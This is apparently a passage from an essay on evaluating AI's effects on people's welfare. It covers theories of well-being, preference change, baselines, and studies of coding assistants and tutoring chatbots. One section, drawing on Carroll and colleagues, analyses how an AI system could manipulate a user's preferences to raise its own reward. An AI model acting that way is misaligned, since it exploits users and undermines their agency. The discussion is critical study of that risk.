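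A hedonist can reply that people may refuse to plug in because they fear a malfunction, worry about those they would leave behind, or prefer the life they already have. She can add that many people would hesitate to leave the machine for an unknown life outside if they learned that they had always lived in it, so refusing to plug in isn't clear evidence that reality matters. But part of the objection remains. If two lives felt exactly alike, but one was spent among friends and the other among paid actors who despised the person they entertained, most parents would choose the life with friends for their child. Whether the friends must be real has practical consequences for an app that simulates friendship.

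Moore raised a related objection. A hedonist must prefer a world that contains only pleasure to one that has slightly less pleasure but also contains knowledge, love and beauty. Moore found this absurd, though a hedonist could accept it.

Preference theories handle Nozick's case more easily. They hold that an effect is good for someone if it gives her what she wants, and people want to write a novel, not just feel as if they are writing one. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied or ever finds out. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard classes hedonism and desire theories together as subjectivism, since both identify good ends by reference to a psychological state.

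The theory that your life goes better when your preferences are satisfied counts too much, because people have preferences about the whole world. In one of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger with a serious illness, feel sympathy and strongly want him to recover. You never hear of him again, but years later he recovers. Your preference is satisfied, yet it would be strange to say that your own life has gone better. The natural repair is to count only welfare preferences, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) define in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as preferences about outcomes that affect one's own welfare. This definition already uses the notion of welfare, so it can't also explain it. It is also hard to apply to the mother of a sick child. Her child's recovery surely makes her life go better, but she wants the child's health, not her own relief.

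Adaptive preferences raise the opposite difficulty. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adjust what they want to what they can get. Imagine a patient who has waited eight hours at every visit to the emergency department and no longer minds. Software that halves her wait satisfies no preference of hers. Even if she learned that other hospitals are faster, she might still not mind. Yet adaptation isn't always a defect. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted too, and no one would dismiss his new preference for that reason.

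Objective-list theories avoid both problems by holding that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods includes health, knowledge, friendship, freedom, peace, "adventure and novelty" and a good reputation. He was listing what is good in itself, not only what is good for the person who has it, but objective lists of welfare include much the same items. On these theories, a shorter wait can be good for the contented patient because it protects her health.

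But someone has to write the list and decide how much friendship outweighs how much pleasure. The theory can also imply that something improves a person's life even if they have no use for it. For example, a hermit who has thought carefully about friendship and chosen solitude may reasonably ask why more company would be good for him.

Sen's capability approach accommodates the hermit better because it looks at what people are able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but the one who fasts could eat. Sen calls the things a person does and is her functionings, and the set of functionings open to her is her capability. Two people with the same resources can have different capabilities. For example, a cyclist can dismount and climb a flight of steps that stops a wheelchair user. Sen refuses to set one list of capabilities for every purpose and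 leaves the selection to public discussion, while Nussbaum proposes a definite list.

The capability approach still requires judgment about which opportunities matter, and opportunity alone is not enough. A person with every option open may be miserable, and a baby needs care rather than the option of receiving it. Capability is also harder to observe than income, since records rarely show the options people leave unused.

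These theories disagree about whether the app has been good for Omar. According to hedonism, it has if he is happier over the long run, and according to a simple preference theory, it has because he wants it. Friendship is on nearly every objective list, so a list theorist will probably think he is worse off. Someone who follows Sen will ask whether he could still ring his friends or whether they have stopped answering. An evaluator who measures only how often Omar opens the app has in effect picked a crude preference theory and ignored the possibility that the app created the preference.

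### When the system changes what people want

Micah Carroll and colleagues give this problem a formal treatment in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system takes an action in some state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. In their version, the Dynamic Reward MDP, the person's reward function can change and the system can influence it. They write R_θ(s, a, s′) for the reward of moving from state s to s′ by action a, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same step can then receive different scores:

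R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′), where θ and θ′ are different preferences.

An invented calculation shows what this does to Omar. At the start, he values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening with the app at 1. If the app keeps him chatting for two Fridays, his preferences shift, and from then on he values friends at 1 and the app at 4. If the app encourages him to go out instead, he does so and his preferences stay as they were. Over ten Fridays the totals are:

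| Preferences used to judge | App encourages him to go out | App keeps him chatting |
|---|---|---|
| His early ones, throughout | 30 | 10 |
| His later ones, throughout | 10 | 40 |
| Those he has on each evening | 30 | 34 |

His early preferences favour going out, and his later ones favour the app. One compromise is to score each evening by the preferences he has at the time. A system that maximised the total score would then have an incentive to change his preferences so that he is easier to please.

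The bottom row also has a technical flaw. Because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, we can halve Omar's later numbers. The total for chatting then falls to 2 + 8 × 2 = 18, and going out has the higher total. No such change affects which option ranks first in the upper rows, because each row uses one set of preferences throughout. Adding the value of an earlier evening to that of a later one requires comparing Omar's earlier utilities with his later ones, and we can't infer this comparison from his choices at either time.

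Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may reward questionable influence when preferences can change. They compare eight natural notions of alignment and find that each may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. An app would be too risk-averse, for example, if it could influence someone only when every present and possible version of him would approve. It could hardly recommend a piano lesson, because some possible version of him would resent the hours of practice.

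When someone's preferences change, whether the earlier or later ones have more authority depends on how the change came about, not simply on when the person held them. Most people trust the later preferences of a gambler who has recovered from an addiction, but the earlier preferences of someone whom an app has made dependent on it. A preference that grows out of better information or honest reflection has a much stronger claim to be the person's own than one that someone else has engineered for profit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point, describing preferences as layered over different time horizons and partly constructed through interaction. If satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's agency and one that shapes what they want can both pass.

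Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider whether a system could serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. They think this helps when people learn new facts or find out what they enjoy, but not when their informed preferences change, for instance because they take up a new way of life. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves would require weighting those selves, and would treat one person as a collection of moments. Omar could perhaps say in advance which kinds of influence he accepts, but the app may change his views about that as well.

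### Norms for a role instead of preferences

These difficulties are part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' wider case against what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment. Alignment is the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. The preferentist approach aims to satisfy people's preferences, which it treats as an adequate representation of those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference is only an ordering of options and doesn't include the reasons behind it. Without the reasons, a system can't tell how a preference should extend to a new situation. If Omar chose the app last Friday because it was raining, his choice gives the system little evidence of what he would prefer on a dry Friday.

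They also argue that some values resist comparison. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone who can't rank the two has incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are worth having.

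There is a difficulty even in finding out what people prefer. Many systems that learn from behaviour assume Boltzmann rationality, under which a person usually but not always picks what she prefers:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. Suppose Omar picks the app over his friends 73% of the time. With two options, the formula implies that β times the utility gap between the app and his friends is about 1. This is equally consistent with a positive β and a preference for the app, or a negative β and a preference for his friends. In the second case, he would regularly act against his own preferences, much as people describe a compulsion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule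 out such interpretations. They suggest assuming instead that people reason sensibly with limited time and attention, which allows for mistakes but rules out systematically acting against their own preferences.

Their alternative is to align each system with norms suited to its social role. All the relevant stakeholders should negotiate these norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a user wants, leaves hard choices to her while helping her understand them, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse a request to harm them.

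Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the developers train the original model to score well. But the people making the comparisons usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than which answer would make their own lives better. In Geach's terms, they judge whether something is a good answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences "can serve as proxies for our values" but shouldn't be the target.

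A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Several of the objections are to representing preferences with a single fixed utility function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list formal tools that allow incomplete preferences, such as utilities with several components or a range of values. They also accept reward-based methods in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. They grant that a good assistant still has to learn what each user prefers.

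Calling preferences a "proxy" also understates their authority. If a competent adult understands two treatments and prefers the one with fewer side effects, her doctor shouldn't overrule her, even if a theory of her values favors the other. She may be wrong about what is best for her, but it is her decision. In *Beyond Preferences*, a good assistant likewise leaves hard choices to the user, so the paper's account differs less from a moderate preference theory than the title suggests.

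The defender can reply that a role must itself be justified before its norms can justify anything. A perfect casino host keeps gamblers happily at the table, and software could meet every standard of that role while ruining the people it serves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge the role by standards that none of its stakeholders, including the gamblers, could reasonably reject. But the gamblers need some view of what is good for them in order to object, and while they are at the table, that view may come from the casino.

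Role norms have a clearer advantage when preferences change. Omar's early and later preferences favor opposite behavior from the app, but developers who follow a norm against manipulation can rule out engineering the shift without first deciding which preferences are right. They would still need to know what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that the line between legitimate and illegitimate changes in people's values is not obvious, and Omar's app could cross it just by being pleasant company every Friday.

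## Choosing the comparison and following the effect to people

Whichever theory of welfare is right, nobody can say whether the app has been good for Omar without some idea of how he would otherwise have spent his Fridays. He has lost something by using it if he would have been out with friends, but it may have helped if he would have been alone in front of the television. Zhan's definition of an effect requires the same kind of comparison.

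Statisticians express the comparison with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each alternative. Let Wᵢ(B) be the time patient i waits if the hospital uses triage system B, and Wᵢ(0) the time she waits under current practice. The minutes B saves her are

Wᵢ(0) − Wᵢ(B).

She visits the emergency department once, under one system, so nobody observes both numbers. The hospital can instead estimate the average effect of B by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether B runs that day. Over enough days, the two groups of patients will be much alike, so the difference between their average waits estimates that effect.

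An average saving of four minutes could mean that every patient saves four minutes, or that half save 14 minutes and the other half wait six minutes longer. Researchers can use the trial to distinguish these cases only if the patients who wait longer share something the hospital has recorded, such as their age or language.

### The baseline in the hospital example

In the invented hospital, B saves four minutes of waiting per patient compared with current practice, and C saves ten. Patients therefore wait six minutes longer under B than under C. The two vendors can truthfully make opposite claims about whether B shortens waits, because B's vendor compares it with current practice and C's vendor compares it with C.

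This matters less for ranking the systems than one might expect. Suppose the hospital gives one point for each minute of waiting saved per patient, three points for each additional urgent case caught per 10,000 patients, and one point for each staff minute saved per patient. (These weights are invented too, and justifying real ones is a separate problem.) The scores are:

| Option | Compared with current practice | Compared with C |
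|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 0 |
| B | 14 | −1 |
| Current practice | 0 | −15 |

Each score in the right-hand column is 15 lower than its neighbour, and the order is the same. This holds for any additive value function, one that multiplies each effect xₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the results. If cₖ is the effect of the new baseline, the score becomes

Σ wₖ(xₖ − cₖ) = Σ wₖxₖ − Σ wₖcₖ,

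and the last term is the same for every option. A hospital that scores its options this way can choose between them without settling which baseline is correct. But the verdict on B alone changes. If "beneficial" means scoring above zero, B is beneficial compared with current practice and harmful compared with C.

The ranking can change if the hospital judges losses more severely than gains, as prospect theory predicts people will. If each loss counts double, A still comes first when the comparison is with current practice, because no system loses anything. Compared with C, A saves two minutes of waiting and two of staff time but misses one urgent case, which gives 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, so C beats A. Two hospitals with the same weights could therefore make different choices if only one of them already uses C.

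The right baseline depends on the decision. If the hospital could buy C for the same price, comparing B only with current practice makes B look better than it should, but if C isn't for sale, its ten minutes are irrelevant. Current practice can also differ from last year's. If a hospital was already about to hire two more nurses, waits would have fallen anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that drop to the software.

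### Benefit and harm as differences

On the counterfactual account, an event benefits a person if it leaves her better off than she would have been without it, and harms her if it leaves her worse off. This fits most cases and makes claims about benefit testable, at least on average. It gives strange results when a backup cause would otherwise have had the same effect, and when the event is someone not acting.

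In cases of pre-emption, a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose triage software sends a man with appendicitis home, and his appendix bursts. Without the software, an exhausted nurse would have assessed him and made the same mistake. He is no worse off than he would have been, so on this account the software didn't harm him. The nurse didn't harm him either, since she never saw him, so apparently nobody's mistake harmed him.

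The nurse did nothing to the man, which counts against saying that the software and the nurse harmed him together, even though he would have been fine if both had been reliable. Defining harm as causing a bad state, such as pain, avoids the comparison but makes it hard to explain what is harmful about a painless death. I don't think a hospital needs to resolve this to evaluate its software. For deciding whether to keep the system, the counterfactual answer is the useful one, since removing the software wouldn't have saved the man's appendix. But a court deciding whether he deserves compensation shouldn't excuse the vendor on the grounds that somebody else would have made the same mistake.

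Pre-emption also inflates claims of benefit. An accurate alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may add nothing if doctors have already started treatment. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) discuss the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system that missed 67% of sepsis cases in an outside test and raised alerts for 18% of patients. To find out what the system contributed, they would ask whether its alerts identified patients who weren't already receiving antibiotics.

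Omissions cause a different difficulty. Suppose the hospital buys A, and over the next 10,000 patients staff miss three emergencies that B would have caught. Whether buying A harmed those three people depends on what the director would otherwise have done. If she would have bought B, the purchase left them worse off, but if she would have bought nothing, it probably didn't, because A catches the same number of emergencies as current practice.

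The account also treats failures to help as harms. If a vendor plans to donate its software to a poor clinic and then changes its mind, the clinic's patients are worse off than if it had gone ahead. Most people would say the vendor failed to benefit the patients rather than harmed them. A natural fix is to compare each person's situation with what she was entitled to. The clinic's patients had no claim on the gift, whereas the three emergency patients may have had a claim to B's level of detection, if that is the accepted standard of care. This gives more believable verdicts, but the baseline now depends on a view about what hospitals owe their patients, which can't be settled by measuring outcomes.

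An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by naming the comparison. People can check the claim "three more missed emergencies than under B" even if they disagree about what "harm" means.

### Capability before and after

Mondal and Bhardwaj, of the University of Maryland, apply the idea of a counterfactual difference to generative AI. They define utility as the change in a stakeholder's capability to achieve a goal through interacting with an AI system. This differs from the utility of decision theory, which represents preferences. In their notation,

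U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t),

where u is the stakeholder, G her goal, y the AI system and its outputs, D the setting in which she uses it, and t the time of measurement. C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of her decisions and how much she remembers, so U is a list of changes. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow a weighted total for reporting purposes, but they warn that aggregation can itself conceal things.

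C_before can refer to either of two states. An evaluator interested in immediate help uses what the person can do without the system at the same point in time. An evaluator interested in lasting change uses what the person could do before she ever had the system. The results can be far apart, as in this invented example of Lena, a junior programmer whose employer gives her a coding assistant in January:

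| Situation | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lena in January, before she has the assistant | 50 |
| Lena in July, with the assistant | 80 |
| Lena in July, with the assistant switched off | 55 |
| In July, similar programmers who never had it | 65 |

With the assistant, Lena completes 80 − 55 = 25 more tasks than she would without it. Her own ability has risen by 55 − 50 = 5 tasks, but programmers who started at her level and never had the assistant improved by 15, so she is now ten tasks behind them. A manager who saw only the gains of 25 and 5 might wrongly conclude that the assistant is good for her skills as well as her work.

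Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, but neither of their reference states accounts for this loss. The formula needs another reference state: what the person would be able to do now if she had never used the system. They recommend comparing people working alone with people working with AI, which would provide the missing number as long as the people working alone had no earlier access to the system.

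The formula also fits badly when the stakeholder doesn't interact with the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj include the eventual users of software among the stakeholders in a coding assistant. The assistant affects those users only through the programs that engineers write with it, which is a derived effect in Zhan's sense. They may gain a lower price or fewer crashes instead of any new capability.

### Three ways an evaluation can miss the effect on people

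Mondal and Bhardwaj attribute the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness to three failures. One, which they call proxy displacement, is treating a convenient metric as if it were the thing that matters. Their clearest example is an American algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs to find those who needed extra care. Black patients had on average 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without this bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of automatic enrolments instead of 17.7%. The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still be a poor guide to need, so a harder test of cost prediction wouldn't have fixed this failure of construct validity.

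Temporal collapse means mistaking performance at one moment, often with the AI's help, for a lasting ability. Mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews find only weak and mixed evidence of benefit over longer periods. The remaining failure, distributional concealment, occurs when a good average hides poor results for some people. In personalised learning, weaker pupils may gain much less than stronger ones while the average score rises.

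The evidence for how common these failures are is weaker than Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest. They give the number of cases as 28 in the abstract, 25 in a later section, and 24 in the caption of a table that lists 28. They chose cases in which a benchmark and real use diverged, so the collection can't show how often that happens. Some entries don't document a divergence. For example, the entry on tutoring software notes that researchers seldom measure whether pupils can apply what they learned to new problems. This is a gap in the evidence, and pupils might do this very well.

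The main example is explicitly hypothetical. A large organisation is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports that it scores 89% on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests, and that engineers complete tickets 32% faster. A fuller evaluation then yields a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. The example explains the method well, but nobody measured these numbers, so they are not evidence that assistants harm junior engineers.

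Measuring real people for months is expensive, so Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using language models to simulate users and predict how their skills will change. They acknowledge that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system under test, and would allow one only after it has been calibrated against data from real deployments. That restriction is sensible, but it still requires someone to collect the deployment data.

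### From faster coding to software that people use

Researchers have real data on coding assistants, and the results change considerably with the point at which they measure. The first effect an engineer notices is on the time a task takes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial of this for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The researchers estimated

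S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The result was S = +0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The trial is therefore good evidence of how those tools affected the time spent on those projects. It is also a reason not to rely on stakeholders' estimates of how large a benefit has been, since these developers were experts judging their own work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

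Developers care about more than time, however. One developer, invited back for a later study, hesitated because "I really like using AI!" Someone who loses twenty minutes on a two-hour task but finds the work less tiring might reasonably keep the tool, though an employer paying by the hour might disagree.

The trial's tools are now well over a year old. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the estimates suggested that the tools reduced task time, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

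METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the comparison without AI had become hard to get. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away others. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more.

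Some of this selection was present from the start. A participant in the 2025 trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he avoided submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial therefore estimated AI's effect on the tasks developers were willing to submit, which isn't quite the same as its effect on all their work.

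A saved hour benefits other people only if someone puts it to good use. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, though it warned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately. Another approach is to track what happens to the code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who hadn't adopted a tool at the time might have been using AI privately, so they would have made a poor baseline. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that work alongside her and agents that complete whole tasks on their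 own. For developers who adopted all three, the estimated increases were:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

An evaluator who measured lines of code would report a revolution, and one who measured releases would report a 30% gain. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks: people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified, one-stage version of such a model with equal weights, output is

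Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage. Start with both at 1, so that Y = 1. Doubling X raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26 unless people also put in more effort.

A release may still be of no use to anyone, so Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which they inferred from ratings or downloads, hadn't risen on any of the four. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience had grown.

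This is the closest any of these studies comes to the people software is for, and it gives reason to doubt that more code has so far meant more benefit for them, though it doesn't measure that benefit. An app that a nurse builds for the twelve people on her ward may be worth more to them than a popular game is to its players. People might also be replacing bad apps with better ones without using more apps in total, although the growing number of apps with almost no audience is some evidence against this. Good new apps may take longer than three months to gain users. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

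### One company's target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Whether the company succeeded depends on the baseline. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed over the year, as well as AI. In their main estimate, He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same months, and found a smaller increase of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of AI use.

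Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimate the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. The developers weren't assigned to AI at random, so the data can't establish the size of the effect.

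People can game a target, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Developers also produced more new features and more bug fixes, but without records of the original faults, nobody can tell how many fixes repaired mistakes AI had introduced. The researchers conclude that their checks are evidence against gaming but "do not show the value of the added code".

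The records do show that some of the burden fell on reviewers. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Monthly spending on one of the AI tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, much faster than the number of pull requests.

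The executive who set the target may see all this as success. A reviewer who now approves twice as many changes, often without comment, might disagree, but He and colleagues didn't measure how reviewers felt. Even less is known about the company's customers, including whether they got better software or wanted the extra features. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

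The gain also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may partly explain why Becker and colleagues found no time saving in long-established projects. A manager who applies an average from one kind of project to another could be wrong about whether her engineers benefit at all.

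### After the help is withdrawn

Lena's invented numbers have a real counterpart in a school experiment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. According to the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes at a school in Turkey each had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

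The classes differed only in the practice period. Some pupils had their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program running on the language model GPT-4. A further group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, along with instructions to give hints instead of answers. The results, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

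| Help during practice | Difference in practice score | Difference in exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 |

The differences are measured against pupils without AI, who averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 in the exam. GPT Base therefore raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

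An evaluator who looked only at the practice period would have recommended both programs, and asking the pupils wouldn't have changed her mind. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have otherwise. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it that repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless think its mistakes mattered less than pupils' habit of relying on it for answers.

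Comparison with the control group shows that pupils who used GPT Base did worse, on average, than they would have done with only their textbooks. A before-and-after comparison could have shown an improvement, because those pupils may well have known more after the session than before it.

AI doesn't always have this effect on learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they learned about a new topic. In the March 2026 draft, AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more looking for information. This could plausibly explain the different result, since a chatbot can replace the effort of solving an equation but can also explain an unfamiliar subject to someone who wants to understand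 it. GPT-4 was also an early model by 2026 standards, but students could ask a more accurate model for the answer just as easily.

Neither experiment followed students for long. The Turkish pupils sat each exam straight after practising, so their scores don't measure what they remembered by the summer. Exam scores are also only a proxy for what matters to each pupil. A pupil who needs mathematics to enter university, or to notice a chatbot's mistakes, loses more if she can't solve the problems alone than one who will always have a reliable tutor on her phone. The two might reasonably disagree about whether GPT Base was good for them.

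## Combining several measured effects into one value function

Two pupils can accept everything Bastani and colleagues measured and still disagree about GPT Base, because the experiment didn't measure how much an exam point is worth to each of them compared with a practice point. In the experiment, the program raised practice scores on average by about 2.5 times as much as it lowered exam scores. A pupil who cares only about these two effects should want the program if an exam point is worth less than about 2.5 practice points to her.

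Multi-attribute utility theory is the main method for combining several effects into one number. An attribute is a scale, such as minutes of waiting saved, that measures how far an option achieves one objective. The standard book on the method began as a manuscript by Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. In a survey of the method, *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) complains that analysts may spend several years modelling the consequences of a decision, and the person in charge then spends perhaps a week working out which ones she prefers.

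Kelvin Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976) applies a similar idea to shopping. It assumes that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers' preferences concern these characteristics, not the goods themselves. *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) dates the approach to 1966 and links it directly to the multi-attribute models of consumer researchers. With this approach, the director of the invented hospital can score a new triage system without interviewing patients again, if she knows what a minute and a caught emergency are worth to them. But she can't buy A's speed together with B's detection, because each system's characteristics come in fixed proportions.

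### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a patient gives one point for each minute of waiting saved and five for each additional urgent case caught per 10,000 patients, and ignores staff time. A nurse ignores waiting, gives one point for each urgent case, and gives four for each staff minute saved. Applied to the hospital's table, their weights produce these values:

| System | Patient (weights 1, 5, 0) | Nurse (weights 0, 1, 4) |
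|---|---|---|
| A | 12 + 0 = 12 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| B | 4 + 15 = 19 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| C | 10 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

B is best for the patient and worst for the nurse, and A is the reverse, although both of them accept every measurement.

The ratio between two weights is an exchange rate. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. The patient would wait up to five minutes longer to lower her own chance of a missed emergency by 1 in 10,000. Across all 10,000 patients, that would come to about 833 hours of extra waiting for each case caught. Choosing A over B saves only about 444 hours of waiting for each case missed, so it is a bad trade for her.

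The patient doesn't need to know her exchange rate precisely. If catching an urgent case is worth w minutes to her, the systems score 12 for A, 4 + 3w for B and 10 + w for C. A is best when w is below 2, C when it is between 2 and 3, and B when it is above 3. B is therefore still her best choice if she can't decide whether catching a case is worth 4 minutes or 40.

### Units and ranges

A weight is a number of points per unit, so it has to change when the unit does. When the hospital switched to counting urgent cases per 100,000 patients, each case counted ten times as much, and adding up the rows of its table made B the winner instead of A. Dividing the weight for urgent cases by ten would have kept the original totals.

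The same mistake is harder to spot when evaluators normalise their data, which usually means rescaling each column so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the hospital does this for waiting and urgent cases and gives each a weight of one half. C wins narrowly. Then a vendor offers system D, which catches three additional urgent cases, as B does, but makes patients wait four minutes longer than they do now. Nobody would choose D over B. Yet adding it to the comparison changes the winner:

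| System | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| D | – | 0.50 |

Before D was added, the waiting column ranged from 4 to 12 minutes, so equal weights made eight minutes count as much as three urgent cases. With D, the column ranges from −4 to 12, so 16 minutes now count as much as three urgent cases. Each minute counts half as much as before, though nobody decided that it should. To keep the original trade-off, the hospital would have to give waiting twice the weight of urgent cases, and C would then rank first again.

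Nobody can usefully say how important waiting time is without knowing how much waiting time is at stake. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, describe critics who objected that people ignore this range when they rate importance directly. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* support the objection. An attribute's weight should rise as its range widens, but people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range.

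### When effects can be added

Adding weighted effects assumes that the exchange rate between any two of them stays the same whatever happens to the rest. Keeney calls the corresponding condition preferential independence. A pair of attributes meets it if a person's preferences about that pair don't depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. This condition could easily fail in the hospital. A nurse's spare minute is more valuable when the software misses many emergencies than when it catches nearly all of them, because she can use it to recheck the queue. The exchange rate between staff time and waiting would then depend on how many emergencies the software catches.

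With three or more attributes, if every pair is preferentially independent of the rest and the person's preferences are reasonably continuous, an additive function represents her ranking of outcomes that are certain:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃).

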